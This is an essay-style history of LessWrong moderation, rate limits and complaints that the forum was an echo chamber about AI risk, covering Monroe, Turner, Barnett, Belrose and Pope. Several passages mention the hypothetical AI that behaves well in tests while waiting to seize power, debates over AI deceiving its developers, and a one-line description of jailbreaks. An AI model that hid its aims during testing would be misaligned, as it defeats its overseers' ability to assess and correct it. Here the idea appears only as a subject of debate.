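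He suggested asking people who downvote a comment whether they also want its author to write less, and counting only the downvotes of those who say yes. Bhauth doubted that voters would answer objectively or look at enough of the author's history to judge. During the earlier discussion of rate limits, another user had proposed using the median score instead of the sum. In the example above the median is +1, so one terrible comment would have had no effect. Someone else agreed that a single heavily downvoted comment shouldn't be enough to trigger a rate limit, but the system kept using the sum.

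The limits can affect dissenters because people who take an unpopular side in a busy thread can lose a lot of karma quickly. One user gave the example of someone whose comments usually get +2. If 18 of their last 20 comments get +2 but two on a hot controversy each fall to −19, the total is −2, and they may have to wait an hour between comments. If those two fall to −21, the total is −6 and the wait can be a day. Another user worried that a small group with a lot of karma could use the limits to stop people from pushing back, and said this possibility would make them less eager to argue for an unpopular view.

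The rate limits ignore agreement votes, so Belrose's unpopular reply to Byrnes would have improved her standing under them, assuming it got about as much karma on LessWrong as on the Alignment Forum.

One moderator believed the automatic limits affected very few people, but accepted that even a rare penalty might discourage others in ways that are hard to measure. Raemon thought moderators should tolerate limiting some good but controversial users by mistake, because mediocre comments also do damage. But he found it reasonable to think that even one such mistake was too many.

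### Gerald Monroe and the *Time* article

The best-documented case is that of Gerald Monroe, who doubted that AI would bring doom. He thought that pausing AI would have enormous downsides, and that other users imagined a superintelligence free of ordinary physical limits. On 7 April 2023, three days after the new policy, the moderators restricted him to one comment a day. They told him that he commented a lot and that, judging by their own impression and the votes, most people did not find his comments helpful enough.

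Ruby gave Monroe a more specific reason. Some of Monroe's objections to Yudkowsky's *Time* article amounted to saying that the disaster might not happen. Ruby told him that "'may not' is not sufficient argument", and that he had to give probabilities and explain why his differed from other people's. Ruby also pointed out that Monroe had just under 1,000 karma from nearly 900 comments, which meant that the average comment got little response. Ruby wrote that the rate limit served as Monroe's warning.

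Monroe objected that a warning should come before a punishment. He also noticed that a beginner could collect a little karma and then comment freely, while his own limit had no end date. He had written 99 comments with more than 5 karma, though only one of them, at 55, had done really well. Raemon apologized for not telling him how the limit might end, and blamed the team's haste. When Raemon checked, Monroe's last 20 comments averaged 0.9 karma, including his own votes. If his own vote added one point to each, other readers had given him a total of −2, for which the 2025 rules would allow three comments a day. The April 2023 limit was therefore rather severe by the moderators' later standard, though his average had been lower when they imposed it.

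Another user, who often found Monroe frustrating, asked the moderators not to make him wait more than two hours between comments. The user wanted to be able to argue with people who thought building AI was straightforward, and few of them were left on the site. Someone, apparently a moderator, replied that such conversations were welcome but should not come up under every technical post. The concern is reasonable because a critic who repeats one objection everywhere can spoil discussions between people who have already accepted or rejected it. An objection that is fine once can therefore justify a limit if it is repeated many times.

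Some months later the moderators limited Monroe to one comment and one post a week for three months. They said no single comment deserved a ban, but cited the overall pattern, repeated flags from the new automatic system, and two complaints from users who were not moderators. They wanted him to try harder to understand other people and to stop making false claims about what they believed. He felt the moderators had given him nothing concrete enough to learn from.

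### The limited users of April 2024

In the spring of 2024 the moderators rate-limited Monroe again, along with a group of other users. He suspected that they were targeting people who shared his views on AI, so he checked the karma and AI views of the users on the list. His complaint, posted on 4 April 2024, has a positive score of 63 points and 83 comments on LessWrong.

He acknowledged that the list did not support his suspicion. He labelled at least four of the limited users as doomers. Others had got into trouble over subjects unrelated to AI risk, such as a defence of religion. Another user thought that one person on the list had been posting what looked like advertisements. One limited user guessed that a bad April Fool's joke had caused the limit, and did not contest it.

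Monroe's count shows that moderators didn't limit only people who doubted the danger, but a milder bias against them is still possible. He left out several users with negative total karma because he thought the reason for their limits was obvious, and he did not compare the people on his list with the site's other commenters. If optimists wrote a tenth of the comments on AI but made up a third of the people limited for such comments, they would be overrepresented even if the list included many pessimists.

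Monroe's list of rate-limited users includes one optimist from the earlier comparison, Noosphere89, who had posted "Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment" six months before. Monroe thought this limit was undeserved and attributed it to one heavily downvoted comment about AI, which he considered reasonable. The moderators did not publicly explain the decision. Habryka, who by then was again taking part in such decisions, said he felt good overall about limiting everyone on the list.

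A moderator called kave explained that the team had found these users by trying out a rule. It flagged anyone who had received about five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, on comments from the past year that already had negative scores. Kave and Habryka then reviewed the cases by hand and rate-limited about 60% of the people flagged. Kave did not think the rule had "an amazing track record so far". Users whom moderators limited by hand got no explanation when they tried to comment, and kave accepted that the team should probably have built a way to give them one.

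The moderators let off 40% of the flagged users, which suggests that the review was more than a formality. But reviewing flagged users can correct only mistaken flags, not missed ones. If established users are quicker to downvote a poor comment by an optimist than an equally poor one by a pessimist, as Raemon's description of the voting implies, only the optimist is flagged for review. Two moderators could then judge every flagged case fairly and still limit more optimists than they should. They could also notice poor comments themselves, however, and Habryka said that the flag was only one of many things that drew his attention.

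### Can moderators judge reasoning apart from conclusions?

Habryka answered Monroe with a long account of how he moderates. He tries to judge how someone's comments affect the discussion, and gives little weight to how hard the person is trying. He thinks a harmless comment can still be worth removing if it makes better ones harder to find. He prefers something closer to case law than to fixed rules, because people would go as far as any clear rule allowed. He thinks he owes explanations to long-standing users and relatively little to new ones. He admitted that the team had not given the established users on Monroe's list enough chance to argue back.

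He also wrote that he tries "really hard to not build an ideological echo chamber". Before limiting someone, he asked himself whether he was doing it because they disagreed with him, and he felt that he set a substantially higher bar for limiting opponents than for limiting people on his own side. He did feel free to judge people's methods, and thought LessWrong was probably the wrong place for people who mainly argue from authority, dislike talking in probabilities, can't keep several conflicting models in mind, or resist breaking a problem down into mechanisms. He wanted users to complain if moderators ever limited someone for a conclusion reached by reasonably sound methods.

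The leading optimists' arguments meet those standards. Pope explained his view of human evolution by comparing how probable the evidence was under two theories, which is the style of argument the Sequences teach. Belrose and Pope's case for control is about the mechanics of training a network. Optimists can reach their conclusion without methods the moderators dislike, so a need for such methods doesn't explain why they didn't do better on LessWrong.

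It is harder to separate the two for ordinary sceptics. Monroe later wrote that a simple idea with strong evidence behind it is nearly always the least wrong, and that nobody should complicate a theory until the evidence demands it. Many engineers and scientists would agree, and someone who follows that rule will give little weight to arguments about machines that nobody has built, and will usually be less worried about AI. Ruby's demand for a probability was a fair objection to Monroe's reasoning, since "it may not happen" is also true of a plane crash with a 90% chance of happening. But Monroe thought the burden of proof was on the person predicting the catastrophe, and he said that he had given probabilities anyway. A moderator may therefore mistake a disagreement about the burden of proof for a failure to reason in probabilities.

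Arguing from authority raises a similar problem. A newcomer might reasonably point out that the typical machine learning researcher in Grace's survey was far less worried than Yudkowsky. LessWrong's regulars believe that most of those researchers haven't thought about the question properly, so the remark can look like poor reasoning to them. A newcomer who cites Yudkowsky is also arguing from authority, but readers who share his view may not notice.

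The required background includes conclusions as well as methods. One participant in the 2023 discussion said they were disinclined to approve certain beginners' posts about AI, such as those that overlooked the orthogonality thesis or treated AI too much like a human being. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, is widely accepted among people who study AI risk, including many who are not especially worried. A beginner who assumes that a clever machine must be kind has missed something important. The other example is more awkward, because the similarity between human learning and AI training is central to Pope's case. Pope can defend the comparison in detail, but a beginner who offered a rough version of it could easily look like someone who had not done the reading.

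Habryka's higher bar for opponents, if he keeps to it, would offset some of this. But he was describing how the decisions felt to him, and people are poor judges of their own fairness. A better test would be to give several people rejected comments with the conclusions reversed and ask which they would have approved.

Habryka preferred rate limits to bans because limited users could still complain about the limits, as Monroe did, and keep talking under their own posts. He had also found that moderators could reverse a limit without much fuss, while a ban quickly led to a bitter argument. Ruby had worried a year earlier that some limits were "80% of a ban" without feeling that way to the moderators. Both seem to have been right. The team used to keep a growing list of troublesome users but do nothing, because banning them seemed too harsh. Once moderators had a milder penalty, they were willing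 to use it in doubtful cases, and dissent that irritates people is often a doubtful case.

One user argued that banning people outright was more honest than rate-limiting them, because a forum that bans people is at least open about excluding them, while rate limits distort the debate in a way that readers can't see. If ten people would have objected to a post but five of them have used up their comment for the day, the thread makes the community look more united than it is.

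### What happened to the leading optimists

Pope, Belrose and Barnett do not appear in the moderators' notices about Monroe and other users, or in Monroe's own list of limited users. An automatic limit of a day or two might have gone unnoticed, since the site did not at first publish a history of such limits. Someone would probably have mentioned a longer one, since people freely discussed the treatment of much less prominent users. Monroe would have had good reason to mention a limit on Belrose, but he complained only about her downvotes.

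Cannell is the only leading optimist known to have been in trouble with the moderators. They publicly warned him for mass-downvoting another user, TekhneMakre. He had downvoted about 40 of TekhneMakre's posts and comments within one or two hours, with a median of eight seconds between votes, in roughly the order they appeared on TekhneMakre's profile. The moderators concluded that he had not read them first. They cancelled the votes and told him they would probably ban him for several months if he did it again.

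Cannell's warning was for mass-downvoting, not for the views in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Mass-downvoting is one of the oldest offences on the site, and moderators had banned a user for it in 2014. It is particularly serious when downvotes can lead to a rate limit, because one person could use it to silence an opponent. If anything, the warning was lenient. The incident shows that optimists could also use the karma system against people they disagreed with.

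Established authors were less exposed to the new limits than commenters like Monroe. In April 2023 Raemon said that he would give much more leeway to people who had written something like three posts with at least 75 karma each. Pope's three essays about Yudkowsky and evolution would be enough to qualify him. Another suggestion was to be lenient with anyone who had two posts that had either passed 100 karma or been curated, meaning that moderators had chosen them for special promotion. Both tests favour people who write posts over people who only comment, so an optimist who made an argument as good as Pope's only in comments would not have had this protection.

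Besides tolerating dissent, moderators can reward it by curating posts. Their clearest public endorsements, such as the advice to read Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin", went to partial critics. Counting curated posts, grouped by their authors' views, would test the moderators' taste better than these recommendations do, especially if the count separated optimists from partial critics like Christiano.

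### The ban of Said Achmiz

A much larger argument over the moderators' discretion followed in August 2025, when Habryka banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz was a long-standing user known for bluntly criticizing other people's posts. The moderators had been in dispute with him since at least April 2023, when a thread about his quarrel with another user, Duncan Sabien, drew 560 comments. At one point they had limited him to three comments per post per week. The argument was about how he criticized people and had little to do with AI.

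In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka described two ways he thought a forum could go wrong: what he called the Sneer Attractor, where contempt replaces argument, and the LinkedIn Attractor, where people protect one another's reputations and nobody says anything critical. He thought much of the heat in arguments about Achmiz came from people who feared one or the other, and he believed Achmiz was pushing LessWrong towards sneering.

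Optimists have reason to care where the moderators draw that line, because it is hard to say that a forum's central belief is badly mistaken without seeming to look down on the people who hold it. Some readers would take Cannell's opening remark about Yudkowsky's writing talent as a sneer, and others would take it as a fair point about expertise. A moderator has to decide which it is, and may more easily forgive an insult aimed at someone they don't admire.

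Zack M. Davis, who had written the imaginary debate that did well in the Review, defended Achmiz at length in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). He called Achmiz the wisest person he knew, in the sense that Achmiz could tell when he did not understand something and did not pretend to understand it. Davis argued that the site-wide ban was unjustified because LessWrong already let authors who found Achmiz unbearable stop him from commenting on their posts.

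One defender of the moderators' approach replied to such criticism that a place like LessWrong needs someone with taste who trusts their own judgment, and that moderating too little was a much bigger danger than moderating too much. This defender claimed personal authority for moderators more openly than Habryka did in 2024, when he said that his mandate covered only the forum's shared standards of reasoning. Relying on a moderator's own judgment leaves dissenters with less to appeal to, though it may be a good way to run a forum.

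Davis's alternative would not necessarily be better for optimists. In 2023 Achmiz had complained that Sabien had blocked several critics from commenting on a post that proposed discussion rules for the whole site. He estimated that the blocked users together had about three times as much karma as Sabien. Habryka agreed that if the team ever made such rules official, the author's block list should not carry over. On an ordinary post, though, the author's list still applies, so a pessimist tired of answering optimists could block them from commenting without asking a moderator.

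## The complaint that LessWrong was an echo chamber

Even a forum with fair votes and fair moderators can be an echo chamber if its regular users share one view and ignore evidence against it. Some researchers had worried about this for years. In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a thread from about 2019 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, one of them wrote that the audience mostly shared certain assumptions about AI safety, loosely "the MIRI viewpoint". The researcher didn't hold those assumptions, and guessed that they put off other people in machine learning even more. In February 2023, a comment by 1a3orn on the state of the field led a user to ask whether LessWrong was "just wrong" about AI.

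The fullest complaints came at the end of that year. On 5 December, four days after Byrnes answered Belrose and Pope, Bird Concept (2023) asked for open feedback in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?* and got 286 comments. Alexander Turner wrote that he mostly felt bad about the site. He slightly dreaded logging on, didn't expect to find much insight there, and saw a lot of groupthink, although he thought it had eased over the past year or two. He liked many of the moderators but had little faith in them, and he worried that he would lose their goodwill by saying all this. Matthew Barnett strongly agreed with part of Turner's comment. He also complained that people had changed their account of what the alignment problem was, which made the field's record look better than it should.

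Turner is a partial critic, and Barnett is optimistic only about avoiding sudden catastrophe, so the discontent extended beyond committed optimists. But another user called LessWrong their favourite website and thanked the team for an "epistemically sane environment". A third disliked the groupthink but valued the people who spoke up against it, and named Turner as an example. A thread that asks people how they feel mostly attracts those with strong feelings, so the balance of happy and unhappy comments is weak evidence of how users felt overall.

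The particular complaints are easier to check. Turner, Barnett and others said that pessimists had ignored good news from GPT-4, misremembered their own past positions, and avoided bets and testable predictions, and that arguing with them changed nothing. An older suspicion that LessWrong's readers agreed with one another about AI lay behind these complaints. Any one of these claims could be true of a forum without the others being true.

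### Good news from GPT-4

Older writing on alignment often describes machines that follow instructions too literally. One user in the thread recalled the standard example of an AI that is told to get someone's mother out of a burning building and blows her out of the window. Such accidents no longer seemed a major worry to this user, because when GPT-4 misunderstood a request, a person would often have been confused by it too.

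This had surprised Barnett because in 2019 he had thought it plausible that getting a model to behave as well as GPT-4 would be hard and might need new methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Instead, a fairly simple method seemed to be enough. People rated a model's answers, a second model learned to predict the ratings, and training pushed the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Barnett argued that when a problem takes much less work than expected, people should conclude that it was easier than they thought.

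In another discussion, Barnett wrote that the evidence from GPT-4 was not conclusive but was "not zero either". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of an AI that behaves well in tests while it waits to become powerful enough to misbehave. Barnett thought current language models plainly weren't doing this. In his view, they did what people wanted without seeking power, and they were general enough that Bostrom's warning should have applied to them if it applied to any AI yet built.

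A pessimist can accept all of that and still expect a more capable system to be different. But the complaint was that pessimists would not count GPT-4 as even slightly reassuring. Whether they should have done so depends on what they had expected before it existed.

### What pessimists had said before

Barnett imagined that somebody built a good cleaning robot between 2024 and 2029, one that tidied a room as its owner intended without breaking any vases. He thought a substantial part of the problem would then be solved by the standards of a blog post he had read in 2019, and that people should admit it. He predicted that many LessWrong users would instead say that this had never been the hard part, that they had always expected a machine of roughly human ability to be easy to instruct, and that the danger began with machines far more capable than that. He thought some versions of this answer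 came close to gaslighting, depending on who gave them, though he later added that not everyone had made the same mistake.

Several people answered with old texts and memories. One quoted a comment from an earlier discussion of how to stop robots from breaking vases. The commenter had said that the proposed method might help with housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping somewhere short of superintelligence, and had warned that a large body of such research could make things worse if it worked on present systems and failed on very intelligent ones. Another person quoted a MIRI paper. "The Value Learning Problem" warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". A third remembered people close to MIRI complaining that work on ordinary machine learning missed the hard part, and gave the example of a talk in which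 Ryan Carey argued that one well-known scheme for learning people's preferences would not make an AI accept correction.

These replies show that people distinguished ordinary obedience from the control of a superintelligence before GPT-4 existed, so the distinction wasn't invented afterwards to save the theory. But the MIRI paper is a weaker defence than it looks, because it predicts that understanding might come without obedience, and GPT-4 mostly has both. Anyone who cites the paper against Barnett has to add that the two will separate later, in stronger systems, and the quoted sentence gives no date for that.

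Barnett also asked why it was so hard to find people saying at the time that the vase examples were not meant to represent the difficult part of the problem. If everyone had known that a human-level machine would be easy to instruct, he argued, somebody should have predicted it plainly. He expected people to disown earlier worries by saying that one researcher had held them and the rest had never agreed, and he asked whether they had recorded their disagreement. One respondent had a partial answer. They had not been very excited about teaching machines human values, though most of their laboratory worked on it. In a 2020 post they had stressed a different danger, that a system might come to pursue goals other than the ones it was trained on.

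Both sides relied on a handful of quotations chosen to make a point. Barnett could show that some researchers had treated specifying goals as a serious difficulty, and his opponents could show that others had not. Both could be right, because people working on alignment in 2019 disagreed about what made it hard. That disagreement weakens the complaint of revisionism against the group as a whole, and counts somewhat against the idea that the group had only one view. It doesn't excuse anyone who once worried about specifying goals and now denies it, but identifying such a person would require comparing their old and new statements.

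Turner had a similar grievance about his post "Reward is not the optimization target". He said people kept telling him that most researchers had already understood its point. One participant said that both of its main claims had been around since at least 2019, and quoted their own post from December of that year. Another asked how Turner's claim differed from Yudkowsky's observation that evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making them want to. The idea clearly had some precedent, but Turner reported that he had spent four years and thousands of hours on closely related questions before he saw the point, in about ten minutes, while reading a paper that assumed the opposite. Specialists can miss an idea that has been in print for years, so Turner and his critics may both have been telling the truth.

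### Bets and predictions

Turner was frustrated that people who warned of extinction so rarely bet on their views or attached numbers to them. He had recently tried to agree on a bet with Nate Soares and failed. Paul Christiano had tried the same with Yudkowsky during their published conversations, but Turner remembered them agreeing only to a bet on how long AI would take to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thought had little to do with the risk. He suspected it was no coincidence that many of the best-known ideas in alignment made no testable predictions until takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's abilities, had begun.

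One reader thought this was not an honest summary of the conversations. This reader understood Yudkowsky to have said that a destination can be easier to predict than the journey. Someone who knew physics could have predicted that people would one day send a probe to the Moon, even without knowing how good rockets would be in five years. Yudkowsky did not claim special insight into the next few months of AI research, so it made sense that he wouldn't bet on them. But Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything, partly because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano. That is a claim about track records, and anyone who makes it should be able to name a few cases where they would predict better. Turner said that a list of concrete bets that Yudkowsky had offered and Christiano had refused would have persuaded him more than the reply did.

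Oliver Habryka was willing to look for bets, and expected that he and Turner would find plenty to disagree about. But he compared this to making predictions about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, before it collapsed. He expected AI to look great until it exploded, and thought this was central to why the problem is hard. Turner replied that a theory compatible with anything before the explosion should lose credibility to a rival that predicts the present more precisely.

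Turner was relying on Bayes' rule, the same reasoning about probability that Pope used in his reply to Mowshowitz. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a pessimistic theory and 20% confident in an optimistic one, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under the optimistic theory, a model like GPT-4 had a 90% chance of following instructions well. Under the pessimistic theory, which was vaguer, the chance was 45%. When GPT-4 does follow instructions well, the odds fall to 2 to 1, because the result was twice as likely under the optimistic theory. The reader should now be about 67% confident in the pessimistic theory, down from 80%, even though the result didn't contradict it.

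If the pessimistic theory had also given 90%, the odds would stay at 4 to 1. Habryka believed this was his situation. He said his model and Turner's would probably make the same short-term predictions, so both would earn equal credit, and the evidence that could separate them would come later, when everyone might be dead. He would count it against his view if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years. Turner denied that their predictions were the same. He used one set of ideas for both everyday AI research and the question of risk, so his estimate of how hard alignment would be rose and fell from week to week. He also thought the pessimistic ideas popular on LessWrong naturally implied, though not with certainty, that it would be extremely hard to get GPT-4 to help people.

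The mathematics alone could not settle this argument. Turner was right that a vague theory should lose to a precise one that gets things right, and Habryka was right that two theories with the same forecast earn the same credit. They disagreed about the probabilities pessimists would have given, before GPT-4, for how such a model would behave. Few pessimists had written any down, which is the best argument for Turner's original complaint. If more had published them in 2019, readers in 2023 would not have had to reconstruct them from old comment threads.

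Another participant admitted to feeling defensive about having no early predictions from their own model of the risk. They thought there were legitimate reasons to expect no obvious warning until it was too late, and compared demands for immediate bets to "tactical social attacks", made unintentionally by people who ought to know better. In their view, a pessimist who accepts such a bet will probably lose it, and one who refuses looks like a blind believer. They added that this might sound exactly like what a blind believer would say. Someone else suggested that people avoid putting numbers on the end of the world because the subject is so grim that they can only discuss it with some detachment.

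One long-standing writer on the site had hidden posts about alignment from their home page because they did not want to belong to a community that liked unfalsifiable political claims. They wanted LessWrong to adopt a rule from computer security, under which anyone who says a system is unsafe has to demonstrate the flaw. This would have made the arguments easier to judge, but it would also have favoured the optimists, because nobody can safely demonstrate the failure that pessimists fear most.

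The complaint that LessWrong members didn't bet on their beliefs is too broad to apply to the whole forum. One user listed members who traded on AI questions at Manifold, a prediction market site, and congratulated them for betting on their beliefs. The complaint fits a few prominent pessimists better. Another reader asked Turner why he focused so much on Yudkowsky and MIRI. The reader suggested that if Turner thought he had dealt with their concerns, he could turn to other people's, including the reader's own worries about AI built on shard theory, which the reader had not seen shard theorists address much. The comment received many upvotes, which baffled somebody who later argued that MIRI's influence was an obvious reason to focus on it. But the reader had a point, since most of Turner's evidence concerned one organization and the people around it.

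### Whether arguing changed anyone's mind

Turner said he saw little reason to join discussions on LessWrong, because nothing he wrote there seemed to matter. He said some people held that no experiment before takeoff could count as evidence, and that if he rebutted one philosophical argument, they would probably turn to another for the same belief. He thought commenters often rehearsed impressive reasons for what they already believed and put their effort into not looking stupid.

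Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had been arguing with Turner about whether AI systems would learn to deceive their developers, gave a kinder explanation. He said that each of them had thought about the subject for years, in far more detail than a comment can hold, so it would be strange if a short exchange changed their minds, and neither was unreasonable to stay unconvinced. Hubinger thought the only good way to have such discussions was privately and in person, but that LessWrong was one of the least bad alternatives. He thought Twitter was substantially worse on every point Turner had raised, because it mostly rewarded put-downs and drove people further apart, while careful writing could still sometimes do well on LessWrong. Turner agreed that LessWrong was better than Twitter overall.

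About a year later, Turner said he no longer accepted Hubinger's explanation, which he thought made people feel good but wasn't true. He had changed his mind quickly on questions he had studied for years. Early in 2022, he gave up his whole view of alignment within two weeks because of Quintin Pope's arguments, most of which he read in comments on shared Google documents. Soon afterwards, he came to his insight about reward in ten minutes. When an experiment seemed to contradict shard theory in early 2023, he went for a walk and considered whether the whole theory was wrong. He later found that he had plotted the data incorrectly.

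These examples show that people can study a subject for a long time without becoming slow to change their minds. Pope's arguments also reached Turner in writing, so writing itself isn't the obstacle. But none of the three changes of mind happened in a public comment thread. One happened in a private exchange with a collaborator, and the other two happened when Turner was alone, reading a paper or looking at a graph. This is consistent with Hubinger's preference for private discussion, where there is no audience and nobody keeps score. Turner thought the site was partly to blame, because showing readers signs of social agreement made truth-seeking harder. The researcher who complained about the MIRI viewpoint in 2019 had also mentioned moving a discussion with Turner from the forum to private messages.

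Some people changed their minds in public, usually on small points. Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that he had misread parts of Pope's essay on evolution, and Pope accepted Yudkowsky's correction about the podcast. Larger changes may have been more common among people who only read. One reader, who had followed LessWrong for more than ten years and used to think that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were basically right, thanked Turner in the thread and said that reading him, Pope, Cannell and Belrose had changed their mind. This reader now thought that theories without data are almost always wrong in many ways, and gave the example of supersymmetry, a physics idea that many brilliant people had expected to be true for decades. Another user told Turner that newcomers and other less polarized people were listening and changing their minds, in large or small ways.

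A couple of comments can't show how often this happened, but they do suggest that Turner was looking for results in the wrong place, since the committed opponents who reply to an essay are the people least likely to be persuaded by it. His most serious evidence was his account of a good number of occasions when he seemed to have persuaded someone of one claim, and that a second, unpopular claim followed from it, yet the person still rejected the second claim. Another user asked him for examples of the beliefs involved, but not the people. If Turner's account is right, people rejected the second claim because it was unpopular and not because the argument for it was flawed.

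### Whether unpopular ideas got a hearing

Users also complained about conformity on topics other than AI. The writer who wanted the rule from computer security said they used to post strange ideas on LessWrong straight away, but now held back because they expected a depressing reception. They got fewer replies that built on an idea and more from people telling them not to say it. They attributed this to the community's age, saying that radical ideas in a young community tend to harden into dogma. Another user said that people who reasoned well about wild ideas used to be ignored at worst, but now got downvotes for being controversial.

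Someone who still found the site extremely open to odd ideas asked for examples. This person thought that, if anything, bad ideas sometimes got too many upvotes because users liked to be contrarian. The user who had complained linked a comment, with 29 karma and an agreement score of 18, that had put them off posting. In it, the commenter called one of their arguments about censorship "bullshit". Other readers thought the comment was an objection to the style of argument, which they agreed was poor, and not to the idea itself. One of them had downvoted the original post for that reason. As in the larger disagreement about AI optimists, the author felt hostility to an idea, the voters thought they were enforcing a standard, and outsiders can't tell from the score which it was.

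Another person said they had watched well-researched posts sink because readers disagreed with the conclusions, and wanted posts to have the separate agreement vote that comments had. Someone also called for drastic measures against hero worship, such as hiding usernames by default or hiding scores until a post had been up for a while. One commenter doubted in reply that this would do much, because Yudkowsky rarely commented and the people who commented most did not attract much worship.

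### What the user surveys found

The reader who thanked Turner also asked what the site's silent majority believed, counting people rather than karma, and whether they thought Yudkowsky was basically right. LessWrong's user surveys come closest to answering this. Screwtape, a user who organizes meetups, ran one in early 2023 and another that December, while the feedback thread was active. *2022 Survey Results* reports the first survey, and *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports the second.

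Both surveys asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without any catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. A pandemic or a nuclear war would count as well as AI, and neither survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the survey | 186 | 558 |
| People who answered this question | 161 | 493 |
| A quarter gave this chance of avoiding catastrophe, or lower | 30% | 30% |
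| Median | 70% | 65% |
| A quarter gave this chance, or higher | about 88% | 80% |

Taken as worded, the median answer in 2023 was a 35% chance of catastrophe. A quarter of respondents put the chance at 70% or more, and another quarter at 20% or less. That is too much disagreement for respondents to share one view of the future, even allowing for the other ways civilization might end.

The question was headed "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", which suggests the opposite of what it asked. Screwtape acknowledged the mismatch, and respondents pointed out that someone skimming the survey could easily answer backwards. Such mistakes could make people look more divided than they were. If everyone thought the chance of catastrophe was 80%, those who read the question carefully would answer 20 and those who went by the heading would answer 80, so the results would show two opposed camps even though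 everyone agreed. If everyone had gone by the heading, the median chance of catastrophe would be 65% instead of 35%.

Another question from the 2023 survey avoids this problem. It asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, the statement that claims of the world ending soon "are always hyperbolic and exaggerated". Higher numbers evidently meant agreement, since nearly everyone gave a 1 to the claim that the moon landing was faked. The median of the 407 answers was 2, but at least a quarter were a 4 or a 5. Anyone who takes even one such warning seriously should disagree with the word "always", so a convinced pessimist could hardly give the statement a 4. The people who took the survey therefore probably included a sizeable minority who were not pessimists. However, the statement didn't mention AI, and some of them may have had other prophecies in mind.

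Respondents gave an average of 6.7 out of 10 when asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become so heavy with alignment content, and about a fifth gave 4 or less. Screwtape remembered "echo chamber", arrogance and AI content all coming up often as the worst thing about LessWrong. AI content was also a common answer for the best thing. In the 2022 survey, 10% said that LessWrong was a cult and 27% said maybe, but the question came right after a joke about strangers in hooded robes, so it is hard to know how many meant it.

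LessWrong's users could disagree with each other about AI and still be much more pessimistic than people outside the site. In a discussion of Grace (2023), which presented a survey of machine learning researchers, one user expected LessWrong's users to give more negative answers than the researchers had. Someone replied that a poll of LessWrong had given about 50%. If that figure is right, LessWrong's users were far more worried than the median researcher, who gave 5 to 10%. An optimist could then have seen plenty of disagreement among users and still found that most of them disagreed with optimists.

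The surveys are also better at describing LessWrong's readers than its writers. *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited people who only read the site, and even people who rarely read it but followed related blogs or liked Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. More than 40% of respondents had never posted a comment. Among the 418 who reported their karma, the median was 20, and only a quarter had 300 or more. Most of them had votes that carried little weight, and would have had little effect on the karma of a post by Pope or its place in the annual Review. Optimists would have been affected more by the opinions of a much smaller group, the established users whose votes carried more weight and who wrote most of the replies.

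The user who wanted the poll also guessed that karma and pessimism would rise together. If so, the surveys and the complaints could both be right, because readers as a whole could hold varied views while the core of the community mostly agreed. Screwtape's comparison for 2022 found no correlation between going to meetups and answers to the catastrophe question. If close involvement with the community made people gloomier, that comparison might have shown it, although people who answered the question backwards would have obscured the effect. Meetup attendance is also a poor substitute for karma. The surveys asked about karma too, so anyone with the public data could test the guess directly.

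The surveys were bound to miss some of the people with the strongest complaints, since people who have given up on a forum are less likely to fill in its questionnaire. In *sunwillrise's shortform*, sunwillrise later worried that without steady, pointed criticism, commenters would end up just praising one another. By then, sunwillrise noted, Turner was spending most of his time away from LessWrong, and Pope all of his.

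## Why some optimists moved to their own sites and Twitter

Alexander Turner announced in November 2024 that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong, and he blamed the site. Other dissenters moved more quietly. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope opened their own website in 2023 but kept writing on the forum for months. Matthew Barnett took a later argument with the pessimists to a neighbouring forum. By 2025 several well-known writers with no such grievance, including Yudkowsky, were also posting less on LessWrong, so writers who left weren't necessarily reacting to how the forum treated dissent.

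### The AI Optimism site

Belrose and Pope's site was online by 1 December 2023, when Byrnes responded to its first essay, "AI is easy to control". They estimated the chance of human extinction at about 1%, but Belrose explained in the comments that this excluded people deliberately misusing AI. She expected well-behaved AIs to keep rogue ones in check, as decent people have more or less done with dangerous people for thousands of years.

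Readers responded by citing the slave trade, the genocide of Native Americans and the conquistadors, and one called the whole thing roughly a 50-50 bet. Belrose replied that, based on history, the chance of one rogue group causing doom was far lower. Humanity survived all these atrocities, so they are better evidence against a good future than against a low chance of extinction. One reader also argued that past survival proves little, because nobody would be around to look back if humanity had gone extinct, but Belrose didn't accept this.

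The essay also discussed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. Belrose and Pope called jailbreaks a method of control, since a person writes the prompt and the model obeys, whereas many people take them as a sign that AI is hard to control. Jailbreaks do show that someone can control the model, but that person may be a stranger its developer was trying to stop.

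The site also had a political side. Belrose wrote that she and Pope used "optimism" to mean a belief that alignment is easy, along with "a couple ethical/political values we espouse". She didn't name the values there, but Pope's comments suggest one. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he warned that AI could lead to far more centralized power than is possible today. Oregon State University's February 2024 profile of him, *The conscience of AI*, reports that he also worried about censorship and about a "values lock-in" that would halt social progress.

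At least one member of the optimists' private Discord chat server thought 1% was too low an estimate of the danger from AI. This member had prepared slides arguing that AI systems about as capable as human researchers could do a great deal of alignment work in a couple of months, if a pause or a lead over competitors gave them the time. The member's own estimate had fallen from around 10% to below 5%. A year later, the member was slightly more hopeful about the technical problem but put the overall risk nearer 20%, after counting outcomes such as permanent totalitarian rule.

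### The argument over the name

One LessWrong user was worried by Belrose's mention of "the Optimist community" and asked her not to create rival tribes among people who had been friends. The user denied that most people who worry about AI are pessimists. In 2019 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah had given a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention. The blogger Scott Alexander had put the risk at around 33%, and the researcher John Wentworth had given his plan for alignment better than even odds of working in time.

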